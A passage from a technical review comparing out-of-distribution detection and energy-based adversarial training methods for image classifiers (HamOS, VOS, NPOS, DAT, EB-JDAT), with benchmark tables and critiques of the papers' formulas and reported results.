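Steps 3 and 4 are Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The point moves like a frictionless ball over the energy landscape, and the total energy $H=U(z)+\frac12\lVert q\rVert^2$ should stay constant. Because the point moves in finite steps, $H$ drifts a little, and the method corrects for this by accepting each move with probability $\min(1,\exp(H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}))$. With one such step per round instead of three, this would be Langevin sampling with an accept-or-reject test.

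HamOS also rejects points that may lie inside a class. It estimates how probable the new point is under each class and rejects the point if the highest value is more than about 11% above the highest value for the chain's starting point. The energy considers only two classes, so without this check HamOS could accept a point that is far from both but inside a third.

#### How strongly the energy guides the chains

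The chains' target density is proportional to $\exp(-U)$, which is the average distance in step 2. A point twice as far from the two classes is therefore only twice as probable, a weakness that FIG's original density shares.

With the published settings, the energy matters even less. A random momentum in 128 dimensions has a length of about 11, so three steps of size 0.1 move the point about 3.4 radians, slightly more than halfway around the sphere. The gradient changes the momentum by well under 1 over those steps. If the code follows the published algorithm, a chain's first move ends almost opposite its starting point, and the energy has little effect on where it lands.

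Li and Zhang say their chains don't need to converge, because the aim is variety. They found that several versions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave better detection than a random walk, which supports their choice of sampler. However, the advantage may come from longer moves rather than from the energy.

#### Training on the samples

HamOS fine-tunes the network for 20 epochs on a sum of three losses. The first is cross-entropy on the classifier's output. The second, taken from the earlier method CIDER, pulls each class together on the sphere and pushes the classes apart. The third is meant to make each outlier equally similar to all the classes. It applies a softmax to the similarities between the outlier and the class centres, much as outlier exposure does with the logits. As printed, this term has the opposite sign to outlier exposure's and would reward certainty about outliers. This is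 probably a sign error in the formula, since it contradicts the stated aim.

The detector then scores a test image by the distance from the image's point on the sphere to the $k$-th nearest training point, without using the classifier's confidence.

### What the samples represent

JEM and FIG sample from energies computed from the logits, so their chains depend on the classifier's predictions. HamOS instead uses distance from the training data as its energy. A region can be far from the data without the classifier being confident there, and nothing in HamOS steers samples towards regions where the classifier is confident. For example, its chains start midway between two class centres. Such a point is equally similar to both centres, so a softmax over the similarities cannot give either class more than half the probability.

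HamOS outliers are points on a sphere, but the classifier's usual last layer takes the original features as input, so it assigns no label to the outliers. Training on them can improve the classifier only through the layers shared by the softmax output and the output on the sphere. Better detection is therefore not direct evidence that the softmax output has become less overconfident.

VOS is a little closer to the problem because its outliers pass through the last layer and receive logits. But it selects them for low density under a Gaussian, so it finds confidently classified outliers only by chance.

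A sampled feature vector may also correspond to no possible input. In a ResNet, for example, each of the last features is an average of ReLU outputs, so it can't be negative. A Gaussian draw can have negative values, which no image could produce. Training on such a vector may still help by tightening the boundary around a class, but no input could cause the error it corrects. FIG's samples are valid images, though they may look like static.

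The opposite problem is harder to fix. If the early layers map a photograph of an unfamiliar animal to the middle of the "dog" cluster, the last layer can't distinguish it from a dog, and no outlier placed outside the cluster will change this. Fixing it requires changing how the network computes its features. In VOS, the virtual outliers enter at the last layer, so their part of the loss directly trains only that layer and $\phi$. A pixel-space outlier passes through every layer, so its part of the loss can train them all.

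### Results for HamOS

Li and Zhang report that HamOS improves FPR95 by 27.17% on CIFAR-10 and 5.96% on CIFAR-100, both in relative terms. The table gives the underlying FPR95 values, averaged over five test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, no retraining | 32.2% | 59.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, no retraining | 22.9% | 57.0% |
| VOS | 42.4% | 58.6% |
| CIDER | 16.3% | 49.6% |
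| NPOS | 14.4% | 51.4% |
| HamOS | 10.5% | 46.7% |

NPOS, a 2023 method that adds Gaussian noise to training features near the edge of a class, was the best competitor on CIFAR-10. The improvement over it was 3.9 percentage points, from 14.39% to 10.48%, or 27.17% in relative terms. On CIFAR-100 the best competitor was CIDER, and the improvement was 3.0 percentage points, from 49.64% to 46.68%, or 5.96% in relative terms.

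The comparison with CIDER is the most useful for judging the outliers, because HamOS uses CIDER's loss for the real data. The outliers appear to contribute up to 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on CIFAR-100, but HamOS also differs from CIDER in keeping the cross-entropy loss and a separate classifier output. These differences may explain why HamOS was more accurate than CIDER on CIFAR-10 (94.7% against 94.0%). The original network's accuracy was 95.2%.

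On the full ImageNet-1K dataset, the differences were smaller. HamOS had an average FPR95 of 44.6%, compared with 46.3% for CIDER and 46.0% for VOS. VOS was better than HamOS on two of the four test sets, both made up of scene photographs.

### Near and far outliers in OpenOOD

Researchers who propose a method also choose its test sets and tune its competitors, so tests by others are valuable. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods on the same data, with separate outliers for tuning and testing. They excluded the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet files because of the artefacts. Two of the benchmark's authors, Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li, also developed VOS, so it is not a fully independent test of that method.

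OpenOOD divides the test outliers into two groups. Near-OOD images resemble the training images but belong to other classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Far-OOD images differ in both content and appearance, and include handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, OpenOOD groups the outliers by how hard they are to detect, because they were hard to divide by meaning.

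The table gives AUROC for ResNet-18 networks, averaged over three training runs. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, no retraining | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Energy, no retraining | 87.6% | 91.2% | 80.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 90.9% |
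| VOS | 87.7% | 90.8% | 80.9% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 89.0% |

On near-OOD images, VOS did no better than the energy score of an ordinary network, with differences of at most 0.1 points. On far-OOD images, its one clear gain was 1.6 points on CIFAR-100, but the nearest-neighbour distance reached 82.4% there without any retraining.

This is much less than the improvement in the VOS paper, where AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose by 2.2 points. The networks and test sets differ, and the missing resized images may explain part of the gap. Li and Zhang's tests agree with the benchmark on CIFAR-10, where VOS had an FPR95 of 42.4% and the energy score had 41.9%.

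NPOS shows why near-OOD and far-OOD results should be reported separately. On ImageNet-200, its AUROC on far-OOD images was 94.5%, higher than that of any detector without retraining. On near-OOD images it was 79.4%, about 3 points below the plain energy score. The 2023 benchmark predates HamOS. HamOS's main CIFAR results use the four test sets in OpenOOD's far-OOD group and a fifth set of LSUN scenes. Li and Zhang report results on harder outliers separately.

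Outlier exposure had the highest near-OOD AUROC of the methods tested on each of the three training sets, but it did worse than ordinary confidence on ImageNet-200's far-OOD images. The training outliers may explain both results. Zhang and colleagues took them from ImageNet classes that don't appear in the tests, but many of the near-OOD images also come from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to recognise that kind of photograph as well as unfamiliar content.

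The benchmark also qualifies the argument that feature-space sampling takes little compute, because Zhang and colleagues could not run VOS or NPOS on ImageNet-1K with the resources they had. Each VOS outlier takes little compute to use once it has been sampled, but drawing 10,000 candidates for each of 1,000 classes means sampling 10 million feature vectors for every update.

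## Combining generated samples with adversarial training: EB-JDAT and DAT, 2025-2026

Dual adversarial training (DAT) and energy-based joint distribution adversarial training (EB-JDAT) train a classifier on both perturbed real images and samples from its own energy function. VOS and HamOS do not perturb real images, so they do not train a classifier to withstand small changes to them. RATIO had already combined adversarial training with a search around outliers, but it penalised confidence, while the newer methods act on energy. Their developers mainly wanted one network that classifies accurately, withstands attacks and generates realistic images. Reducing false certainty was at most a secondary aim.

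### How DAT trains

The 2025 preprint on DAT became a conference paper, *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). DAT builds on *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022), in which a network without classes learned to tell real images from outliers that PGD had moved towards lower energy. DAT applies the same idea to a classifier's energy $E(x)$.

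Training starts from a network that has already gone through ordinary adversarial training. Each further update has four parts:

1. Take a real image with its label, and use PGD to find the perturbation within a fixed distance that raises the classification loss most.
2. Take a photograph from an auxiliary set of outliers, pick a class at random, and follow the gradient of that class's logit upwards for $T$ steps.
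3. Add the cross-entropy on the perturbed real image to a second loss, which compares the energy of the altered outlier with that of another real image.
4. Update the weights to lower the sum.

The search in step 2 adds no noise, and only the number of steps limits how far it can go. On CIFAR each step has length 0.1, so 40 steps can move an image by up to 4, compared with 1 in RATIO's training. Yin and colleagues also tried following the gradient of $E(x)$ instead of that of a single logit, but training then often diverged.

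The second loss is binary cross-entropy. It treats $-E(x)$ as the logit of a classifier that separates real images $x$ from altered outliers $\tilde x$:

$$L_{\text{BCE}}=-\mathbb E_{x}\big[\log\sigma(-E(x))\big]-\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\big[\log(1-\sigma(-E(\tilde x)))\big],\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

This is the loss that VOS uses, without the small network $\phi$ between the energy and the score.

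### Why the loss is more stable than JEM's

Like JEM, DAT lowers the energy of real images and raises that of samples. In JEM every image has the same weight, which leaves the loss without a lower limit. In DAT the weight depends on the current energy. It is $1-\sigma(-E)$ for a real image and $\sigma(-E)$ for a sample:

| Energy | Weight of a real image | Weight of a sample |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
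| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

Raising the energy of a generated sample brings almost no benefit once that energy is already high. A sample with an energy of 38, as in Knopov's collapsed JEM runs, would have a weight of about $3\times10^{-17}$ in DAT. But the weights shrink only when the energy is already correct, meaning high for generated samples and low for real images. A real image with an energy of 38 would keep nearly its full weight, so the scaling limits the size of the updates but does not stop the network from making large errors.

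Yin and colleagues trained DAT five times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with different random seeds, and none of the runs diverged. They had to freeze batch normalisation during this stage because the energy loss oscillated and failed to converge when it was active.

### Where the data lie, but not how dense they are

JEM's ideal energy is lower for common images than for rare ones, while DAT's is the same for both. DAT's search goes wherever the energy is lowest, so if one group of real images had a lower energy than the rest, more samples would end up near that group, and training would raise the group's energy until the difference disappeared.

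Let $D(x)=\sigma(-E(x))$ be the network's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real, and suppose the search always finds an input where $D$ takes its highest value, $m$. The average of $\log D$ over real images is then at most $\log m$, and the samples contribute $\log(1-m)$. Their sum is therefore at most $\log m+\log(1-m)$, which is largest at $m=\tfrac12$. To reach this maximum, the network must have $D=\tfrac12$ for every real image and at most $\tfrac12$ for everything else. The energy is then 0 on the data and at least 0 elsewhere.

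The earlier example had three inputs, which appear in the data in proportions 0.8, 0.2 and 0. JEM's ideal energies for the first two differ by $\log 4\approx1.39$, while DAT gives both an energy of 0. Yin and colleagues describe this as learning the support of the data, the set of inputs that can occur, and acknowledge that such a model cannot tell common examples from rare ones.

The theorem is weaker than this description suggests, because it doesn't require the ideal solution to separate photographs from static. "At least 0" includes 0, so a network with zero energy for every possible image also satisfies it. Any classifier can do this without changing its predictions by outputting the logarithms of its class probabilities as logits, since the probabilities sum to one.

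In practice, the separation occurs because the search stops before reaching the lowest energy. Most searches end at images that still differ from real ones, so the network can lower its loss by giving those images a higher energy. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this gap between theory and practice, and say the short search makes the generated images diverse.

### Why adversarial training replaces a gradient penalty

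The 2022 method also needed the R1 penalty, a term borrowed from GANs that punishes steep slopes at real images. For a classifier, it is the average of $\lVert\nabla_x f_y(x)\rVert^2$, where $f_y$ is the logit of the true class. Steep slopes make training unstable because small changes to the pixels then change the energy a great deal. DAT leaves out the penalty, on the grounds that adversarial training already limits the slopes:

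1. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the logits by about $J\delta$, where each row of the matrix $J$ is the gradient of one logit. If $\delta$ has a length of at most $\epsilon$, the change has a length of at most $\epsilon s$, where $s$ is the largest singular value of $J$.
2. Adversarial training uses the worst perturbation it can find, so it should penalise a large $s$. An earlier theorem makes this exact for very small perturbations and a loss that measures how far the logits move.
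3. No row of $J$ is longer than $s$. A limit on $s$ therefore limits the slope of every logit, and also the slope of the energy, whose gradient is minus a weighted average of the rows.

Step 2 applies only partly to DAT, because cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, not on their common level. Adversarial training therefore does not directly limit how steeply the common level changes, although that level matters most for the energy.

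The experimental evidence is better. Yin and colleagues tracked the R1 value while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It stayed bounded with adversarial training but grew by orders of magnitude with ordinary classification training. The network uses the same weights to compute the common level and the differences, so smoothing one may also smooth the other in practice.

### Accuracy, robustness and image quality

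The table compares DAT with adversarial training alone (AT) and with RATIO. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks may move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5 on CIFAR and 3 on ImageNet, except in the ConvNeXt-L rows, where they may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. FID measures the quality of generated images, and lower is better.

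| Training set | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 92.4% | 75.7% | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | RATIO | 92.2% | 76.3% | 22.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT, 40 steps | 91.9% | 75.8% | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT, 50 steps | 90.7% | 74.7% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | AT | 72.2% | 47.8% | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | RATIO | 71.6% | 47.7% | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAT, 45 steps | 65.8% | 45.9% | 10.7 |
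| CIFAR-100 | DAT, 50 steps | 60.1% | 42.6% | 9.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AT | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DAT, 15 steps | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DAT, 30 steps | 56.0% | 37.1% | 5.3 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | AT | 78.3% | 59.4% | 44.5 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | DAT, 110 steps | 76.6% | 57.9% | 4.1 |

On CIFAR-10, DAT with 40 search steps greatly improved the images but lowered accuracy by half a point. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 6.4 points with 45 steps and 12 points with 50. Longer searches gave better images and lower accuracy on every dataset. DAT did not make the networks more robust than adversarial training alone, so the generated samples mainly improved image quality.

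Data augmentation seems to cause part of the drop in accuracy. The classification loss uses heavily altered copies of the training images, while the energy loss uses nearly unaltered ones. When Yin and colleagues used heavily altered images for both losses on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.7%, slightly above adversarial training alone, but FID rose from 9.1 to 15.4.

The paper's main comparison on ImageNet makes DAT look more robust than it is. It reports a robust accuracy of 56.4% for a ConvNeXt-L trained with DAT, against 33.4% for adversarial training. But the adversarial training used per-pixel limits on the perturbations, while the test limited their Euclidean distance. When both networks were trained for the limit used in the test, DAT's robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower than that of adversarial training, as the table above shows.

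The version with Euclidean perturbations produced the best images, with an FID of 3.29. A latent diffusion model scores 3.60 and an autoregressive model 3.30, though larger generators reach 2.27 and 1.73. DAT has an advantage in this comparison because it starts from real photographs. The 44.5 in the table for ordinary adversarial training is the FID of those photographs unaltered, because the best number of search steps for that network was zero. Yin and colleagues also chose the final DAT networks and the number of search steps by FID, which helps DAT a little more.

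#### The cost in computation and auxiliary images

Yin and colleagues estimate that a DAT update on CIFAR-10 with 40 search steps takes about 4.7 times as much compute as an update of ordinary adversarial training. The DAT stage lasts only 26 epochs and follows 300 epochs of adversarial training, so the whole procedure takes about 1.4 times as much compute as adversarial training alone. On ImageNet, it takes between 1.05 and 1.36 times as much.

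For CIFAR, the auxiliary images came from 80 Million Tiny Images. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues took 300,000 photographs from Open Images whose labels did not overlap with ImageNet's classes. DAT can use far fewer, since a ResNet-50 trained with 1,000 photographs had an FID of 6.9, compared with 6.6 for the full set.

DAT can also start every search from uniform noise, without auxiliary images. On CIFAR-10, this version matched the accuracy and robust accuracy of the usual one, but Yin and colleagues report a worse FID, 13.7 instead of 7.6. However, using photographs leaves traces of their backgrounds in the generated images.

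### DAT's confidence on unfamiliar images

The table gives AUROC with confidence as the score. The first figure in each cell is for unaltered outliers, and the second is for outliers that a search has altered to raise the network's confidence. The search may change an image by up to 1 for the CIFAR networks and up to 3 for ImageNet.

| Training set | Test outliers | AT | RATIO | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
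| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.6% / 63.6% | 91.6% / 75.2% | 87.1% / 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.3% / 83.1% | 98.4% / 91.3% | 96.1% / 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 85.0% / 79.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 89.2% / 82.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.3% / 40.9% | 73.2% / 38.0% | 70.3% / 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 87.0% / 48.6% | 84.4% / 43.6% | 82.7% / 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 78.6% / 50.5% | 77.7% / 58.8% | 40.2% / 22.8% |
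| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 72.4% / 53.0% | – | 66.0% / 48.7% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 92.4% / 80.9% | – | 88.1% / 77.5% |
| ImageNet | Uniform noise | 86.8% / 83.8% | – | 69.0% / 62.7% |

On CIFAR-10, DAT detected unfamiliar photographs about as well as adversarial training alone, although it had also trained on a large set of outliers. RATIO, which used the same outliers, did better on all six measures. On ImageNet, DAT was worse than adversarial training throughout. Its one clear advantage was on altered photographs for the CIFAR-100 network, where its AUROC was about 10 points higher than adversarial training's. Yin and colleagues tested whether DAT did worse than RATIO on CIFAR-10 because of its milder data augmentation and found that it did not. They attribute the difference to the methods' different objectives.

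Their explanation is plausible, because DAT's loss can raise the energy of an outlier without lowering the network's confidence in it. For example, logits of (−10, −20, −20) have an energy of about 10, which the loss rewards, but a confidence above 0.9999. The noise results fit this pattern. For the CIFAR-10 network, energy separated uniform noise from real images with an AUROC of 99.95%, compared with 89.2% for confidence. The CIFAR-100 network was usually more confident about noise than about a real test image. JEM showed the same difference between energy and confidence.

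DAT produces realistic samples, but it can also make a classifier much more overconfident on ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.7 percentage points, smaller than for adversarial training (3.4) or RATIO (19.4). But on CIFAR-100 the network was overconfident, with a gap of 18.4 points, compared with 4.2 for adversarial training. On ImageNet, the gap for a wide ResNet rose from 2.7 to 34.7 points with the longest search.

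DAT did make confidence more meaningful close to real images. Yin and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 photographs until each network was about 89% confident in a chosen new class. The images altered using DAT looked more like real images of that class than those altered using RATIO, with an FID to the real images of 25.5 compared with 43.2.

### EB-JDAT's joint model

EB-JDAT comes from *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It keeps JEM's Langevin sampling and adds a model of perturbed images. Jiang and colleagues had noticed that adversarially trained networks give real and perturbed images similar energies, while networks trained like JEM give real and generated images similar energies. They wanted all three kinds of image to have similar energies, so they modelled a real image $x$, its perturbed version $\tilde x$ and the label $y$ together:

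$$\log p(x,\tilde x,y)=\log p(x)+\log p(\tilde x\mid x)+\log p(y\mid\tilde x,x).$$

The first term is JEM's density term, and the last is cross-entropy on the perturbed image, as in adversarial training. For the middle term, EB-JDAT uses a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_\infty\le 8/255}\big(E(\tilde x\mid x)-E(x)\big)\Big].$$

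The inner search starts from a slightly perturbed real image and takes five steps without noise. Each step lowers the logit of the true class, which raises the joint energy of the image and label. The weight update then brings the perturbed image's energy closer to that of the original. DAT's search instead lowers the energy of outliers, and training then raises it.

Equal energies alone would not make a classifier robust. Suppose a real image has logits (5, 0, 0), with an energy of −5.01, and the search changes them to (2, 2, 0), with an energy of −2.76. Training could lower the energy by moving the logits to (2, 5, 0). The energy would then be −5.05, almost the same as the original, but the network would confidently choose the wrong class, which the cross-entropy term has to prevent.

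The middle term is easier to justify as a penalty on the energy gap than as the conditional energy-based model Jiang and colleagues describe. Fitting $p(\tilde x\mid x)$ by maximum likelihood would require samples from that distribution, but EB-JDAT uses the clean image instead. One of the two energy terms must also have the wrong sign as printed. Both subtract the energy of the generated or perturbed images from that of the real images, and the algorithm adds them with the same sign, but training should minimise this difference for generated images and maximise it for perturbed ones.

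### EB-JDAT's benchmark results

Jiang and colleagues built EB-JDAT on two successors of JEM that are more stable than the original. JEM++ keeps each Langevin sample close to the previous one, and SADA-JEM smooths the energy landscape. In their introduction, they claim accuracies under AutoAttack of 68.76% on CIFAR-10, 35.63% on CIFAR-100 and 32.40% on a subset of ImageNet.

The CIFAR-10 figure of 68.76% is a mistake. In the paper's own results, that is the accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The accuracy under AutoAttack is 66.12% averaged over three runs, or 66.30% in a single run. The claimed lead of 10.78 points over the best earlier method is also consistent with 66.30%.

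The next table compares single runs of EB-JDAT with the strongest competitors in the paper. All use a WideResNet-28-10. LAS-AWP and DHAT-CFA are recent adversarial training methods that use no extra images, while SCORE and Better DM add a million images from diffusion models. The attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Method | Generated training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
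|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AWP | None | 87.7% | 55.5% | 64.9% | 30.8% |
| DHAT-CFA | None | 84.5% | 54.1% | 61.5% | 30.9% |
| SCORE | 1 million | 88.1% | 61.5% | 62.1% | 31.4% |
| Better DM | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% | 68.1% | 35.7% |
| EB-JDAT with JEM++ | None | 90.4% | 64.6% | 68.1% | 35.2% |
| EB-JDAT with SADA-JEM | None | 90.4% | 66.3% | 68.4% | 35.6% |

EB-JDAT's claimed leads of 10.78 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.70 on CIFAR-100 are over methods that use no extra images. Compared with Better DM, which uses generated images, it leads by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and has no lead on CIFAR-100. The Better DM figure is also not that method's best, since a larger network with more generated images had already passed 70% on CIFAR-10 in 2023. EB-JDAT's result is therefore not the overall record on CIFAR-10, although it would still be impressive for a network of this size without extra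 data.

These figures are not comparable with DAT's because the two tests limit changes to the image differently. DAT's test allows a Euclidean distance of 0.5, which changes each value by about 2.3 of 255 brightness levels if spread evenly over a CIFAR image. EB-JDAT's test allows each value to change by up to 8 levels.

The ImageNet subset is also much easier than the full dataset. It contains the first 100 of the 1,000 classes, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. EB-JDAT's accuracy there was 63.0% on clean images and 32.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 61.9% and 24.5% for the best competitor.

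EB-JDAT loses some accuracy on clean images compared with ordinary training, which reached 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 80.7% on CIFAR-100. Its generated images are also worse than those of SADA-JEM alone, with an FID of 27.4 instead of 17.4. Training took 32 to 67 hours on one consumer GPU. Jiang and colleagues estimate 1,438 hours for SCORE and Better DM, which train on many more images for more epochs. EB-JDAT still depends on Langevin sampling, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that training on complex, high-dimensional images remains difficult. They chose five steps for the inner search partly to avoid collapse.

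#### What the energy terms contribute

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of the loss from the JEM++ version to see what each one does on CIFAR-10:

| Terms in the loss | Accuracy | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on perturbed images | 89.0% | 63.0% | 173.5 |
| The same, plus the energy gap | 89.8% | 64.7% | 42.6 |
| The same, plus JEM's density term | 90.4% | 64.6% | 39.7 |

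Only the last row uses generated samples, and they did not improve robustness. The energy gap added 1.7 points and made training more stable, since the run with cross-entropy alone collapsed at epoch 41. The first row already shows most of the lead over other methods. Jiang and colleagues describe that row as standard adversarial training, yet its 63.0% is 7.4 points above LAS-AWP, the best method in their comparison that uses no extra images. They do not explain why their baseline is so strong. Something else in the training setup may be responsible, or the attacks may be weaker on these networks than on others.

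#### How strong the attacks were

The supplement gives the JEM++ version's accuracy under each of AutoAttack's four attacks. Accuracy was 64.5% and 65.3% under two gradient attacks, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, and 70.7% under Square, which uses random search. Under FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, it was 90.5%, about the same as on clean images. FAB therefore found almost no successful perturbations within the limit, although the gradient attacks found them for about a quarter of the images. This suggests that FAB did not work properly on this network.

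The standard version of AutoAttack also uses targeted forms of APGD-DLR and FAB, which try several wrong classes in turn and usually succeed more often than the untargeted forms listed in the supplement. If the headline figures also come from the untargeted forms, they probably overstate robustness. AutoAttack lowered the JEM++ version's accuracy by only 0.1 points more than the simpler PGD attack did, but the difference was 2 to 8 points for eight of the nine other adversarial training methods.

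Jiang and colleagues checked whether EB-JDAT merely hides useful gradients from the attacker. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 2.3% as the perturbation limit rose from 4/255 to 32/255, and attacks with many steps were stronger than one-step attacks. Both results would be expected from a network with useful gradients.

In a further test, perturbations made on a different, adversarially trained network reduced EB-JDAT's accuracy to 39.1%. Such perturbations should do less damage than a direct attack, which left accuracy at 64.8%. If both tests used the same limit on perturbation size, the direct attack missed many successful perturbations. But TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, also did far worse in this test, with 22.6% accuracy compared with 56.1% under direct PGD, so the transferred perturbations were probably larger. The supplement does not give their size, which makes the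 result hard to interpret. Running the targeted attacks on the released code would be a better test of the robustness claim.

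## How the cases compare with one another and with adversarial training

DAT and EB-JDAT each run two searches in one training loop, one around real images and one for samples from the classifier's own energy function. Both searches follow a gradient with respect to the input, and the training loop then updates the weights against the inputs they find. However, the two searches correct different faults, and correcting one fault only partly corrects the other.

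### The methods side by side

RATIO, DAT and EB-JDAT also include adversarial training. Their rows in the table describe only their other search.

| Method | Search starts from | Search looks for | Space | Training target | Outside data | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling-image retraining | Random patterns | High confidence in a class | Pixels | An extra class | No | Confidence after a new search, accuracy |
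| ACET | Blurred noise | High confidence in any class | Pixels | Equal probabilities | No | Confidence and AUROC on outliers |
| RATIO | Outlier photographs | Probabilities far from equal | Pixels | Equal probabilities | Yes | Robust accuracy, AUROC on unaltered and altered outliers |
| ICN | Gaussian noise | A high class logit | Pixels | A low logit for that class | No | Test error, one-step attacks |
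| JEM | Noise or stored samples | Low energy | Pixels | Higher energy, balanced against real images | No | Accuracy, image quality, AUROC, robustness |
| FIG | Uniform noise | Low energy, as a stand-in for low entropy | Pixels | High entropy | No | AUROC, accuracy |
| VOS | A Gaussian fitted to each class | Low density | Features | An energy distinguishable from that of real data | No | AUROC, FPR95, accuracy |
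| HamOS | Midpoints between classes | Distance from training data | Features | Equal similarity to all classes | No | FPR95, accuracy |
| DAT | Outlier photographs | A high class logit | Pixels | High energy | Yes, though noise also works | Robust accuracy, image quality, AUROC |
| EB-JDAT | Noise | Low energy | Pixels | Higher energy, balanced against real images | No | Robust accuracy, image quality |
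| Adversarial training | Real images | High loss on the true label | Pixels | The true label | No | Accuracy, robust accuracy |

ACET and RATIO search for inputs on which the classifier is confident, and they penalise that same confidence. If a longer search around the same starting points no longer finds such inputs, training has worked there. Several other methods search with one quantity and train on another. FIG follows an energy but trains on entropy, and DAT raises a single logit but trains on the energy of the whole input. VOS and HamOS search for unusual features whether or not the classifier is confident about them. In these methods, a failed search is weaker evidence that training has removed the false confidence.

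The methods are hard to rank because their evaluations differ, as the last column shows. The main results for FIG, VOS and HamOS are on unaltered outliers, those for EB-JDAT are on attacked real images, and DAT's final networks were chosen by image quality. Yin and colleagues came closest to a common test by comparing AUROC for adversarial training, RATIO and DAT on the same kinds of outliers. They also listed earlier figures for JEM.

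### The label and the search distance

Adversarial training starts at a real example with a known label and trains the network to give that label throughout a small region around the example. This makes sense only where the label remains correct, so the search for adversarial inputs has to stay close to the example.

A search that starts from noise or an unrelated photograph has no correct label to preserve, so it can go much further. When training ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet with DAT, Yin and colleagues limited perturbations of real images to a Euclidean distance of 3, but let the search from outlier photographs take up to 110 steps of length 3, a total path of 330. For comparison, a completely black image and a completely white one of the same size are about 443 apart.

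Without a label, a sample needs some other training target. ACET, RATIO and FIG train the classifier to give it equal class probabilities, while JEM and DAT train the classifier to give it higher energy. Equal probabilities are correct only if the search ended outside all the classes. Adversarial training doesn't need this assumption, because the class of its starting point is known.

The two approaches also reduce different failures. Adversarial training reduces the number of correct answers that a small change to the input can overturn, and researchers measure this with robust accuracy. Training on generated samples is meant to reduce confident answers to inputs that belong to none of the classes. Robust accuracy is undefined for these inputs, so researchers measure confidence or AUROC instead.

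### An example in one dimension

Consider a classifier for single numbers, with training data for class A at $x=-1$ and for class B at $x=1$. It gives class B the probability $\sigma(3x)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Its confidence at $x=1$ is 0.95.

Adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.5 moves the class B example to $x=0.5$, where the loss is highest. Confidence there is 0.82, and the correct label is still B. The search never gets near $x=10$, where confidence differs from 1 by about $10^{-13}$ even though there are no training data nearby.

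Suppose training can change only the slope $w$ in $\sigma(wx)$. The loss at $x=0.5$ is $\log(1+e^{-w/2})$, which falls as $w$ grows, so adversarial training increases $w$. Doubling $w$ from 3 to 6 raises confidence at $x=0.5$ from 0.82 to 0.95, but it also slightly worsens the false certainty at $x=10$ by bringing confidence there even closer to 1. Ordinary training also increases $w$, although at $w=3$ its gradient is only about half as large.

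A search that starts far from the data would find $x=10$, and a confidence penalty would then push down the confidence there. But $\sigma(wx)$ can't be uncertain at 10 and still confident at 1. Lowering the confidence at 10 to 0.6 requires $w\approx0.04$, which leaves a confidence of only 0.51 at 1. If RATIO's penalty at $x=10$ has the same weight as the classification loss, the total loss is lowest at $w\approx0.02$, where the classifier's confidence on its training data is close to 0.5.

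Adding an intercept doesn't solve the problem. The model $\sigma(wx+b)$ classifies both training points correctly only if $w > |b|$. The logit then rises with $x$, so confidence is higher at 10 than at 1.

A more flexible model can satisfy both demands. One example has a logit that equals $3x$ between $-1$ and $1$, returns linearly to zero at $x=\pm 4$, and stays at zero beyond. The table compares this model with the others.

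| Model | Confidence at 0.5 | Confidence at 1 | Confidence at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(3x)$ | 0.82 | 0.95 | Almost 1 |
| $\sigma(6x)$ | 0.95 | 0.998 | Almost 1 |
| $\sigma(0.04x)$ | 0.505 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Logit that returns to zero | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

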